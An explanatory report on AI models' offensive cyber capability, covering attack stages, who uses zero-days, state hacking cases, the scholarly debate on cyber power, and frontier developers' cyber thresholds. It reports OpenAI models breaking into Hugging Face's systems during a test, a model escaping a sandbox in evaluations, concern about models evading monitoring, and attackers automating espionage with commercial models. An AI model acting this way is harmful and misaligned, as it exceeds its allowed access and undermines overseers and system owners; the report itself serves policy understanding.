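# Offensive cyber capability in AI models: criminal misuse and state power

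## What is offensive cyber capability, and who uses it?

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to get into, spy on, alter or disable computer systems without the owner's permission. For most of its history it depended on skilled people and the tools they wrote, but AI models can now do some of the work. They find flaws in code, write programs that exploit them, and carry out parts of an attack with little human help. The companies that build the most capable models test for this ability and sometimes hold a model back because of it, mainly out of concern that criminals and other outsiders would use it. Intelligence agencies and armed forces want the same ability for their own work, and it is hard to say whether a rule written with criminals in mind also covers government use.

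### From a flaw to a goal

Many intrusions start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also includes weak procedures, such as leaving a default password unchanged. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not know of, so no fix exists and every user of the product is open to attack. Definitions vary slightly. NIST's *zero day attack* entry requires the flaw to be previously unknown, while *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), requires only that no security fix be available. Even after the maker issues a fix, attackers can look for systems whose owners have not installed it. The NCSC found that the time between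 the disclosure of a flaw and its use in attacks had shrunk to days.

After finding a flaw, attackers need several more steps to reach their goal. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the arms maker Lockheed Martin, splits an intrusion into seven stages and calls the sequence a kill chain, after the military term for finding and striking a target. Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants engine designs from an aircraft manufacturer. Its hackers first learn who works there and which software the company runs (reconnaissance). They pair an exploit with a program that will let them control a computer remotely (weaponization) and get the package to an employee, perhaps as an email attachment (delivery). When the employee opens it, the exploit runs (exploitation), and the remote-control program installs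 itself on the machine so that the hackers keep their access (installation). The program then contacts a server the hackers run, which gives them a live connection (command and control). In the seventh stage, they copy the designs or move on to another computer that holds them. A saboteur could follow the same first six stages and then wipe the files.

A zero-day helps with one of the seven stages and does not guarantee success. Hutchins and colleagues describe three attempts by one group of attackers over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and found that the package contained a zero-day they had no protection against. The attackers returned in March with the same exploit and a new way of delivering it. By June the defenders had protections in place from weaponization through to command and control. At least one protection worked in each of the three attempts. Hutchins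 and colleagues conclude that attackers of this kind have no inherent advantage, since a defender has to stop them at only one stage. Lockheed Martin watches its networks more closely than most targets do, so the conclusion may not apply widely.

Much of the work in a cyberattack comes after the break-in. Eleven of the fourteen columns in MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a standard catalogue of attack methods, cover what intruders do once inside. An AI model's test results may cover only part of this work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, most tests at the time measured isolated skills and few measured a whole attack.

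### Why one skill serves attack and defence

Finding a software flaw gives someone the same knowledge whether they plan to report it or exploit it. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, one AI system in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency DARPA to improve defences, found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with others that were already there. A criminal could use the same findings to attack that software. Companies also pay people to break into their own networks, because an attempted intrusion reveals weaknesses that a checklist misses. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) extends this reasoning to AI, arguing for deliberately training AI systems in offensive skills, in closed practice networks, so that defenders learn what attacks to expect.

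A dual-use capability may not help attackers and defenders equally. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that finding flaws and repairing them are different kinds of performance. One model might help attackers by slightly improving the search for flaws, while another helps defenders by improving repairs or the detection of intruders, and the outcome depends on how the two interact. Defenders also have more work to do after a flaw is found. They have to write the repair, check that it breaks nothing, and persuade thousands of owners to install it. A hospital or power company needs to know that an AI tool is reliable before using it on its systems, while an attacker can tolerate a tool that fails half the time.

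This is awkward for AI developers because a request to find weaknesses in code looks much the same whether it comes from a bank's security team or a thief. A model that refuses both is safer but less useful to the people who fix those weaknesses.

### The users

The people and organisations that break into computers, or help others do so, differ in what they want, how long they will wait for it and, most of all, what the law allows them to do.

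| User | Usual aim | Patience | Legal authority | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Money, by theft, fraud or extortion | Usually low; an easier target will do | None | Anything from rented tools to large organised groups |
| Intelligence agencies | Secrets, and lasting access to foreign systems | Years | Their own state's law permits it; the target's law forbids it | Very large in the leading states |
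| Militaries | Intelligence for war, and disruption of an enemy's systems | Long preparation, then tied to operations | State orders, and the law of armed conflict in war | Large, often shared with intelligence agencies |
| Police | Evidence about particular suspects | The length of an investigation | A warrant or similar approval, in states that require one | Moderate; many forces buy their tools |
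| Spyware firms | Sales, mostly to governments | As long as customers pay | Depends on export rules and on the customer's own powers | Specialist staff who look for flaws full-time |
| Security researchers | Repairs, along with pay and reputation | Varies | The owner's permission, or their own copy of the product | From one person to teams at large companies |

Labels like these do not grade what an actor can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes this criticism of STIX, a common format for sharing information on attacks. STIX has twelve types of actor, including criminal, hacker and terrorist, but was not designed as a scale for calibrating tests of AI models. An earlier NCSC assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), tried to grade actors, with highly capable states at the top and novices at the bottom, including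 opportunistic criminals and hacktivists, who hack for a political cause. In the middle it placed less powerful states, companies that sell hacking tools to states, and organised crime, all of them skilled but with some limits on their resources. Legal standing plays no part in that grouping, since a government contractor and a wanted criminal can be equally skilled.

Criminals often do not need rare skills. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Verizon's 2025 breach report, in which the two most common ways attackers got in were stolen or misused passwords and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, each accounting for about a fifth of breaches. Many criminal groups build tools and rent them to less skilled customers, which is one reason a small improvement among the most skilled criminals can spread to much less skilled ones.

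When the user of a zero-day can be identified, it usually appears to be a spyware firm or a state espionage group. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's threat analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They could tie 42 of the 90 to a type of user. According to SecurityWeek's report on the review, spyware firms accounted for 15 and probably another three, and state espionage groups for 12 and probably another three. TechInformed puts the number for financially motivated groups at nine, including probable cases. Spyware firms typically sell to police and intelligence agencies, so on these figures about four in five of the attributed zero-days (33 of 42) served a government, or probably did.

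That share is rough, because more than half of the 90 have no known user. Spyware firms also concentrate on phones, where a single break-in often requires three or more flaws used in sequence, so counting flaws makes the firms look more active than counting operations would. Still, given these numbers, zero-days do not seem to be used mainly by criminals. James Sadowski, one of the Google analysts, told Cybersecurity Dive that the spyware vendors are "primary drivers of the zero-day market".

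These firms sell governments capabilities they can't build themselves. Their products range from vulnerability research to ready-made access to a target, according to the British technology trade body techUK (2025). About 100 countries have bought such tools, according to British intelligence figures cited in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). The main international attempt to set limits is the *Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), a non-binding text that 27 countries have signed.

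Militaries and intelligence agencies are hard to tell apart from outside, and in some states they are the same people. The NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn* (2024) describes Russia's use of destructive malware against Ukrainian targets. It also cites an advisory the NCSC had signed with allies about Volt Typhoon, a group that had broken into critical infrastructure in the United States. Some of these users have already used commercial AI. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites Microsoft's account of Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence unit that used language models to research satellite communications and radar and to help write scripts.

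### Where the categories blur

Around 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in virtual assets from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. Within a week, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). By then the thieves had converted some of the assets into Bitcoin and spread them across thousands of addresses. NK News, in *US confirms North Korea behind record-breaking $1.5B crypto heist from Bybit* (2025), described the theft as the largest cryptocurrency heist ever. North Korea stole for money, as ordinary criminals do, but a state doesn't have to fear its own police and can spend the proceeds on anything a government funds.

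Other states leave the stealing to private criminals and protect them. A government that refuses to prosecute or extradite hackers who attack only foreigners gets skilled hackers it can draw on without paying them, and it can deny any connection. Sometimes the link is closer. When the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian criminal group Evil Corp in 2019, it alleged that the group's leader had also worked for Russia's Federal Security Service. Outsiders can rarely prove how much a government knew or ordered.

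AI developers face the same difficulty with their own users. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an espionage campaign, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group (*Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). To Anthropic this was misuse, meaning harmful use by someone outside the developer and against its terms. If an agency of the company's home state (the state with legal authority over the developer) had run a similar operation under a contract that allowed it, the operation would have used the same capability but would not have counted as misuse.

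### Frontier models and what it means to withhold one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most developers of such models keep them closed, which means the trained parameters (weights) stay on servers the developer controls and users send requests over the internet. The developer can then watch for abuse, refuse some requests and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and modify them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. A week later, British and American government institutes published a comparison of its hacking ability with that of the leading closed models. *Sovereign by necessity* notes that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

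A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The cyber threshold is the level of hacking ability at which the policy calls for extra safeguards or limits release. Wordings differ between companies, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms have all published such frameworks, finds that the thresholds mostly focus on help for people with little skill. They generally leave out skilled and well-funded groups, which the Forum thinks may be able to do the greatest harm.

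When a model crosses the threshold, the developer may withhold it from the public. The company's own staff keep using it, and selected outsiders, such as security firms or government bodies, may get access after vetting. The public gets an older model or a version that refuses the more dangerous requests. Most of the world's defenders are left without access, as are foreign governments unless the developer and its home state decide otherwise. *Sovereign by necessity* treats access to frontier models as a part of national cyber defence that another state can take away.

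This leaves two questions. Do thresholds written for misuse also cover the capability that gives states power over others, or do they cover tools that help novices and miss what an intelligence agency would value? And who keeps the capability when the public does not get it?

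## How much power does hacking give a state?

A government that can break into other people's computers can read a rival's correspondence, wreck its machinery, prepare to cripple its services in a war, and watch critics at home. Each of these gives the government some power over people who could otherwise resist it. Specialists have argued for three decades about how much power hacking gives a state. American military planners came to believe that rivals were shifting the balance of power by hacking alone, while a group of political scientists who studied the record thought most operations had achieved rather little.

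### What states have gained

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, entered US government networks through SolarWinds, a company whose Orion program organisations used to monitor their networks. The hackers broke into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and hid a back door in its updates, which customers installed because they trusted the supplier. About 18,000 customers downloaded a tainted update. The SVR went further into only a small share of them, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies by the White House's count. The updates began to go out in March, and nobody raised the alarm until December, when the security firm FireEye investigated a theft from its own network and traced it to Orion. One compromised product had given the SVR months of access to parts of a rival's government, though the value of the operation is hard to judge because outsiders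 still do not know most of what the SVR read.

Sabotage has a shorter record, and most discussions of it cite Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The United States and Israel probably built it. According to a Cato Institute paper on cyberattacks, the worm made centrifuges spin at erratic rates until they broke, destroying as much as 10% of Iran's enrichment capacity in late 2009 and early 2010. Its makers wanted the Iranians to blame unreliable equipment. Ralph Langner, an industrial security analyst quoted in Schneier (2013), *More on Stuxnet*, estimated that well over half of the development cost was spent on hiding the attack.

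Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that broke into American infrastructure, seems to have been preparing for a war. In February 2024 US agencies and their allies said that the group worked for the Chinese state and was positioning itself to disrupt communications, energy, transport and water systems in a crisis. It had kept its access to some networks for at least five years, mostly by using administrative tools already on the machines, which left defenders little malware to find. China denies involvement. The agencies inferred the group's purpose partly from its choice of targets, since a water utility holds few secrets worth years of spying. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has seen the group use its access to disrupt these systems.

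Governments also use these methods against their own citizens. Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli firm NSO Group sells to governments, lets its operator read the messages on a phone and switch on the microphone and camera. Encryption does not prevent this, because the phone has to decrypt a message before its owner can read it. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had used Pegasus to break into the phone of the Polish politician Krzysztof Brejza 33 times in 2019, when he was running the opposition's parliamentary election campaign. State television broadcast doctored versions of his text messages before the vote, which the ruling party won. That party's leader later acknowledged that Poland had bought Pegasus but denied using it against the opposition. Whoever hacked the phone could follow the opposition's campaign from the inside, though nobody can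 show that the hacking changed the result.

### Why sceptics doubt that hacking wins conflicts

For years officials warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a devastating surprise attack on a country's networks. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, Rid (2012) argues that an act of cyber war would have to be potentially lethal, serve as a means to an end, and have a political purpose. He reviews the known attacks case by case and finds that none meets this definition. He classes them instead as sabotage, espionage or subversion, all of which are much older than computers.

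Part of the debate is over whether hacking counts as war. Gartzke, in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), points out that the label would hardly matter if governments could achieve through hacking what they now achieve by fighting. He therefore asks whether hacking can serve the same political purposes as armed force. He divides these purposes into coercion (making an opponent give way by threatening or inflicting harm) and conquest (taking and holding what one wants).

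Hacking is hard to use for coercion because it depends on secrecy. A threat works only if the target believes that refusing will bring severe harm. A nuclear power can display its missiles without making them less dangerous, but a hacker who proves that he can shut down a power station shows its owner where to look for the flaw, and the owner can then repair it. If he gives no proof, the owner has little reason to believe him. Anonymity adds to the problem, because a government cannot give in to an attacker it cannot identify, and an impostor could claim credit for the attack.

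Hacking alone cannot achieve conquest, because most damage done through a network is temporary. Harvard's Belfer Center, which published a short version of Gartzke's argument, calls such effects "soft kills", which the victim can reverse quickly and at moderate cost. Cutting an enemy's communications for a day helps an army that is ready to advance that day, but without an army nearby it causes only a day's inconvenience.

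Gartzke therefore concludes that hacking mainly benefits states that are already strong, since they have the forces to exploit a brief advantage. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay similarly argues from the Natanz case that cyber capability slightly increases the power of strong states over weaker ones. Both writers are sceptical about cyber war, but they think hacking widens existing gaps in power.

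*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) attributes hacking's disappointing record to the constraints attackers face. It treats hacking as a form of subversion, in which someone secretly exploits flaws in a system of rules and turns the system against its owner, as spies do when they infiltrate a ministry. Subversion is cheaper and less risky than war, but the attacker has to stay hidden, and discovery usually ends the operation.

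Maschmeyer argues that, other things being equal, increasing an operation's speed, intensity or control tends to reduce the other two. Speed is how soon the effect comes after work begins. Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are. Control is the attacker's hold on the target system and his ability to predict what will happen when he interferes with it. Working faster leaves less time to study the target, so mistakes and early discovery become more likely. Hitting more systems, or more sensitive ones, requires gaining more access and means more people might notice. An attacker who wants precise results has to spend longer preparing or choose easier targets.

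Stuxnet shows how long it can take to develop a cyber operation with both intensity and control. Forensic evidence suggests that its development took five years. Its makers still lost some control of the worm, which spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident. An antivirus firm in Belarus found it in June 2010.

Maschmeyer tests the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine. Four of them appear here.

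| Operation | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Partial disruption, which Ukraine undid within 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | A blackout, over within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | A partial success, over within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Permanent loss of data, with damage far beyond the intended targets |

He rates the strategic value of the election attack and both blackouts as negligible. One of the blackouts took 31 months of work and caused only 75 minutes of disruption. NotPetya, a worm that destroyed data, moved faster and spread much more widely, but Russia could not confine it to Ukraine, and it disabled much of the Danish shipping company Maersk's network.

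Conditions in Ukraine favoured the attackers. Russian hackers knew the language, Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and many industrial sites used Russian technology. If hacking achieved less than expected there, it would probably do so in harder places too. But Maschmeyer links four of the five operations to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, and a different agency might have chosen better targets. The trade-off between speed, damage and control also holds only for a given level of skill. A more capable team could do better on all three than a weaker one, so the trade-off cannot be used to predict how good the best attackers can become. Finally, Maschmeyer studies only operations that manipulate, disrupt or damage something, not the theft of secrets.

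People who plan such operations do not seem to find them quick either. ALSSA, a US military centre that writes guidance for the armed services, lists as a myth the belief that offensive cyber operations are quick to develop. The disagreement is more about what this slowness implies. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, objected that the verdict of limited usefulness ignores several key factors. In reply, Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, accepted that states can use hacking in many settings, but argued that it tends to work less well as the goal becomes more important and more urgent, which would make it least reliable in a crisis.

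### Whether small gains add up

The sceptics mostly judge operations one at a time. In April 2018 US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations, argued instead that rivals such as Russia and China were using hacking to change the long-term balance of power without military force. Valeriano and Jensen describe this claim, and the new policy of "persistent action" based on it, in a critical paper for the Cato Institute.

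In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that Gartzke's question about coercion misses how states behave online. A government can steal a weapon design without threatening anyone or waiting for a concession, and the victim has to live with the result. Because networks keep all states in constant contact, these opportunities never stop, and a state that waits for one big attack before responding will suffer many small losses in the meantime. On this view, analysts should measure whole campaigns over years, and states should keep finding and closing off openings before their rivals use them.

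Gartzke's point that soft kills are temporary applies to a blackout, but repairing a network does not undo the theft of a document. The Cato Institute's paper on cyberattacks lists the blueprints of the F-35 fighter among the data that Chinese hackers took from the United States. North Korea's theft of $1.5 billion from Bybit is an even clearer case, since the money is useful to a poor state under sanctions and a software update cannot recover it.

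It is hard to measure how much these gains add to a state's power. A blueprint leaves out much of what engineers know from practice, so having the F-35's plans is not enough to build one. Rivals also steal from each other, so the effect on the balance of power depends on which side gains more. Fischerkeller and colleagues can cite many thefts, but to show that these shifted the balance, they would need to estimate how strong China or North Korea would have been without them, which is much harder. Maschmeyer (2021), in *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value*, argues that American strategy overrates the threat's size and novelty. Goldman and Harknett had both worked at Cyber Command, and their theory supports its policy. They may still be right, but their ties to Cyber Command are a reason to want evidence from people with less at stake.

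### What sabotage costs

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that there is no single balance between offence and defence for all of cyberspace. She proposes comparing the attacker's benefit minus cost with the defender's, and these quantities depend on who is attacking whom and for what purpose. Many policymakers assume that attack is cheap and defence expensive, because a defender has to close every gap while an attacker needs only one. Slayton thinks this assumption confuses different kinds of operation.

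Slayton thinks attackers' apparent natural advantage comes mostly from defenders managing complicated technology poorly and from the simple goals attackers usually set themselves. A competent software company checks for common errors before release, and a competent owner scans the network, installs updates and has full access to every machine. If attackers and defenders were instead just racing to find the same randomly scattered flaws, larger systems would have more flaws, and defenders would be less likely to find all of them first.

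Attacks with complicated goals are also harder and more expensive. To sabotage a centrifuge without anyone noticing, hackers have to understand the centrifuge as well as the computer that controls it. Engineers pass on much of that knowledge in person and never write it down, so hackers can't steal it from a computer. The attacker has to get it by traditional spying, which is expensive and dangerous.

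Slayton estimates that Stuxnet cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars, cost Iran only tens of millions in defence, and delayed the Iranian programme by less than three months. In her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she adds that both sides appeared to value the programme at something like $10 billion a year. At that rate, a three-month delay would be worth about $2.5 billion, several times the likely cost of the worm. This calculation is crude, because a delay postpones a programme without destroying it, and Slayton thinks the attack probably strengthened Iran's resolve and encouraged it to develop hacking of its own. But it shows why a high price might not deter a rich state.

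Brandon Valeriano reviewed Slayton's work for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for international historians and security scholars. He objected that Stuxnet was an enormous operation against an isolated plant with cheap defences, and that its payoff deserved more attention than its cost. He also thought it was probably an outlier. Slayton replied that she had chosen the case because it was influential, and that her figures were accurate only to an order of magnitude. Successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, so outsiders can't count everything they spent. Her claim that precise sabotage is expensive is therefore safer to rely on than the exact ratio.

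### What a state has to build

Slayton finds that both sides in the Stuxnet case spent most of their money on skilled labour. In *No Shortcuts* (2022), Max Smeets asks why dozens of states have set up military cyber commands but few have run significant operations. He identifies five requirements.

| Requirement | What it covers | In Stuxnet's case |
|---|---|---|
| People | Staff who find flaws, write code and run operations, with the analysts, linguists, lawyers and managers who support them | Hackers, and engineers who understood centrifuges |
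| Exploits | Code for breaking in, through zero-days or through flaws that already have a fix | Several zero-days in Microsoft Windows |
| Tools | Programs for the work after entry, such as keeping access, moving between computers, copying data or doing damage | Code that changed the centrifuges' speed while operators saw normal readings |
| Infrastructure | Servers and internet addresses for running an operation, and databases and practice systems for preparing one | Control servers and, according to *The New York Times*, test centrifuges in Israel |
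| Organisation | The division of work between units, their legal authority, and rules on who approves an operation | Cooperation between American and Israeli agencies |

Smeets thinks people matter more than exploits, though exploits get most of the public attention. An exploit can lose its value on the day the software's maker issues a fix, and the state then needs someone who can find another. Besides gifted hackers, it needs people to read the stolen documents in the original language, decide which target is worth the risk, and test whether the code will do what the commander expects.

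States also face an organisational problem when their intelligence agency and military have different aims for the same network. The agency wants to stay hidden and keep gathering information, while the military wants to shut the network down, which would reveal the access that the agency spent years acquiring. Someone needs the authority to decide which aim takes priority.

A customer of NSO Group avoids much of this. The firm supplies exploits, tools, most of the infrastructure, and the work of specialists whom a small state could not recruit. The customer still needs officers to pick targets and read the data collected, but police and security services already have them. This helps explain why phone surveillance has spread to so many governments while sabotage on the scale of Stuxnet has not. AI could meet some of the same needs, though probably not all of them equally well.

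### Espionage, war and coercion

The evidence for hacking as a source of power is strongest in espionage and surveillance. Intelligence agencies keep using it, victims keep finding them in their networks, and the benefit doesn't depend on whether hacking can coerce other states. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason why hacking suits spying better than fighting. A commander needs an effect that is predictable, well timed and usually repeatable, while a spy can wait for any day the attack works and may need only one success. The paper finds hacking's record on the battlefield thin. Its authors have little reason to play that record down, since most of them work for the security firms Dreadnode and Cisco and they argue that AI will soon make cyber operations rival bombing.

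Russian cyberattacks accompanied the invasion of Georgia in 2008 and probably helped, but the ground offensive mattered more. In 2016 the United States attacked Islamic State's online infrastructure, but the attacks were only loosely connected to the daily fighting. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it tried to cripple communications and energy systems in the opening stage, but Ukraine recovered quickly. Russian hackers later concentrated on gathering intelligence for missile and drone attacks. In the cases where Bahrami and colleagues do find an effect on the battlefield, the attacker was much stronger than its victim and other forces decided the outcome, which fits Gartzke's account well.

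The US operation in Venezuela in January 2026 may belong with these cases. American soldiers raided Caracas and captured the president, Nicolás Maduro, and the city briefly lost power as they arrived. Bahrami and colleagues count the power cut as a well-timed cyber effect, but they identify no malware and no hacked utility. President Trump said afterwards that American expertise had turned off the lights, and General Dan Caine, the country's most senior military officer, said Cyber Command had contributed to the raid. Neither explained how the power went off, and a bomb or a saboteur could also have caused the blackout. Official statements therefore support some role for Cyber Command. The claim that hackers cut the power is plausible but not well attested, and if they did, they were supporting a raid in which soldiers made the capture.

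Of the kinds of power hacking might give a state, coercion of other states is the most disputed. Criminals often coerce companies with ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. But the gang does the damage first and then offers to undo it for money, which a company can pay without changing its policies. Governments are harder to coerce. When the Conti gang disabled Costa Rican ministries in 2022 and demanded $20 million, the government refused and declared a national emergency. As Bahrami and colleagues note, the US Defense Department conceded in its 2023 cyber strategy that cyber capabilities deter little when a state holds them in reserve or uses them in isolation.

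Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, could become the exception. An American president who believed that China could shut off water and power in the United States might hesitate to fight over Taiwan. But the threat can only deter a president who knows about the hackers' access, and once the US government knew, it told the utilities how to look for it.

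## How do AI safety frameworks define dangerous cyber capability?

Companies that build frontier models can base their cyber thresholds on what a model can do (a capability threshold), how much computing power was used to train it, or an estimate of the risk it poses. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to hacking ability, and risk is hard to estimate reliably. Capability thresholds are the most common choice for cyber risks, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026), the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of its member firms' policies.

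### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has some of the most detailed thresholds and has announced models at both of its levels. Its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers only severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI's lower level, High, applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". For example, the model might automate entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", presumably flaws that would be useful in a real attack. A gang that can attack only a few companies at a time because it has few good hackers could attack many more if a model did the hackers' work. OpenAI expects the damage at this level to come from a larger volume of existing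 kinds of attack, which might upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It also worries that a model that could work alone for long periods and get past the company's monitoring would make every other danger harder to track.

OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model to outside users. Before it uses the model on a large scale internally, it must have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. It must also keep the model under tighter security during development.

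*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, calls the High wording vague and objects that AI might make human hackers far more productive before it automates anything. The wording may already cover this case. OpenAI introduces automation with the word "including", which suggests that a model could remove bottlenecks in other ways. But OpenAI doesn't specify how much faster a hacker would have to work, so it has wide discretion over when a model counts as High.

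A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, equipped with software tools but "without human intervention", it can find zero-days and write working exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise new attack strategies against hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". In the earlier example of the aircraft manufacturer, someone would ask for the engine designs and the model would work out all seven stages itself.

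At this level, OpenAI is concerned about a new kind of threat as well as more of the old ones. It describes "catastrophe from unilateral actors" who hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. A government could be a unilateral actor, but OpenAI does not say so, and the passage mentions armed forces only as victims. The requirements are also stricter than at High. OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, even if it has no plans to release the model.

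OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, weighs test scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

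### The models that crossed the lines

By December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High. Its models had improved quickly at capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 9 July it gave the same rating to the whole GPT-5.6 family, including Luna, the version designed for speed and low cost, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

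A Critical rating followed within weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first Critical model.

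OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits. Because the model might have seen some answers in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. While working on these, Astra found and used two zero-days. In the expert-led tests, it escaped a hardened browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. It also went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened operating system.

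These are strong results, but OpenAI's published examples come from browsers and an operating system, while the zero-day condition requires "many" critical systems. OpenAI seems to have generalised from a few difficult targets, which its framework allows. It offered more evidence on 5 November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model that it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of these vulnerabilities were previously unknown.

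It is hard to tell how much the Critical threshold itself slowed OpenAI down. In July, OpenAI models other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites both that incident and the early evidence about Astra, and describes a two-week pause in some training of OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, but some work on Astra continued under stricter security. It then declared in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. No confirmed Critical model ever had to wait for safeguards, so nobody has yet seen OpenAI apply the full halt that its framework prescribes.

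OpenAI also seems to have reached Critical before it had finished the rules for that level. In April 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI repeated the 2025 conditions and linked to the 2025 framework. The old definition was apparently still in use in November, since The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian-language news report, explains GPT-6 Cyber's rating in the same terms.

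### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 table lists one for cyber, which a model reaches when it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at a severe scale. Uplift is how much better someone does with the model than without it. The definition does not mention zero-days, automation or the attacker's skill, so help for an expert could count as much as help for a beginner. The Forum classes the level as a capability threshold, but Google DeepMind has to estimate risk to apply it, because it must decide how much added harm is enough.

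Anthropic's wording in the same table covers the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples include new chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware, and large network intrusions that are hard to detect. The last example could describe espionage, although "destructive" suggests that Anthropic mainly had sabotage in mind. The Forum lists this passage as a threshold, but in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time, it described a capability that Anthropic would keep investigating. Anthropic promised to test for the capability and to consider tiered access or a phased release, but did not tie it to a fixed set of safeguards.

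Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3 on 24 February, eleven days after the Forum published its table. The table therefore cannot show whether version 3 made cyber a formal threshold, and this remains unconfirmed. In April Anthropic issued version 3.1, which clarified the threshold for AI research and development, and said the changes did not significantly alter the policy's substance. It would be unsafe to treat Anthropic's older wording as equivalent to OpenAI's High or Critical thresholds.

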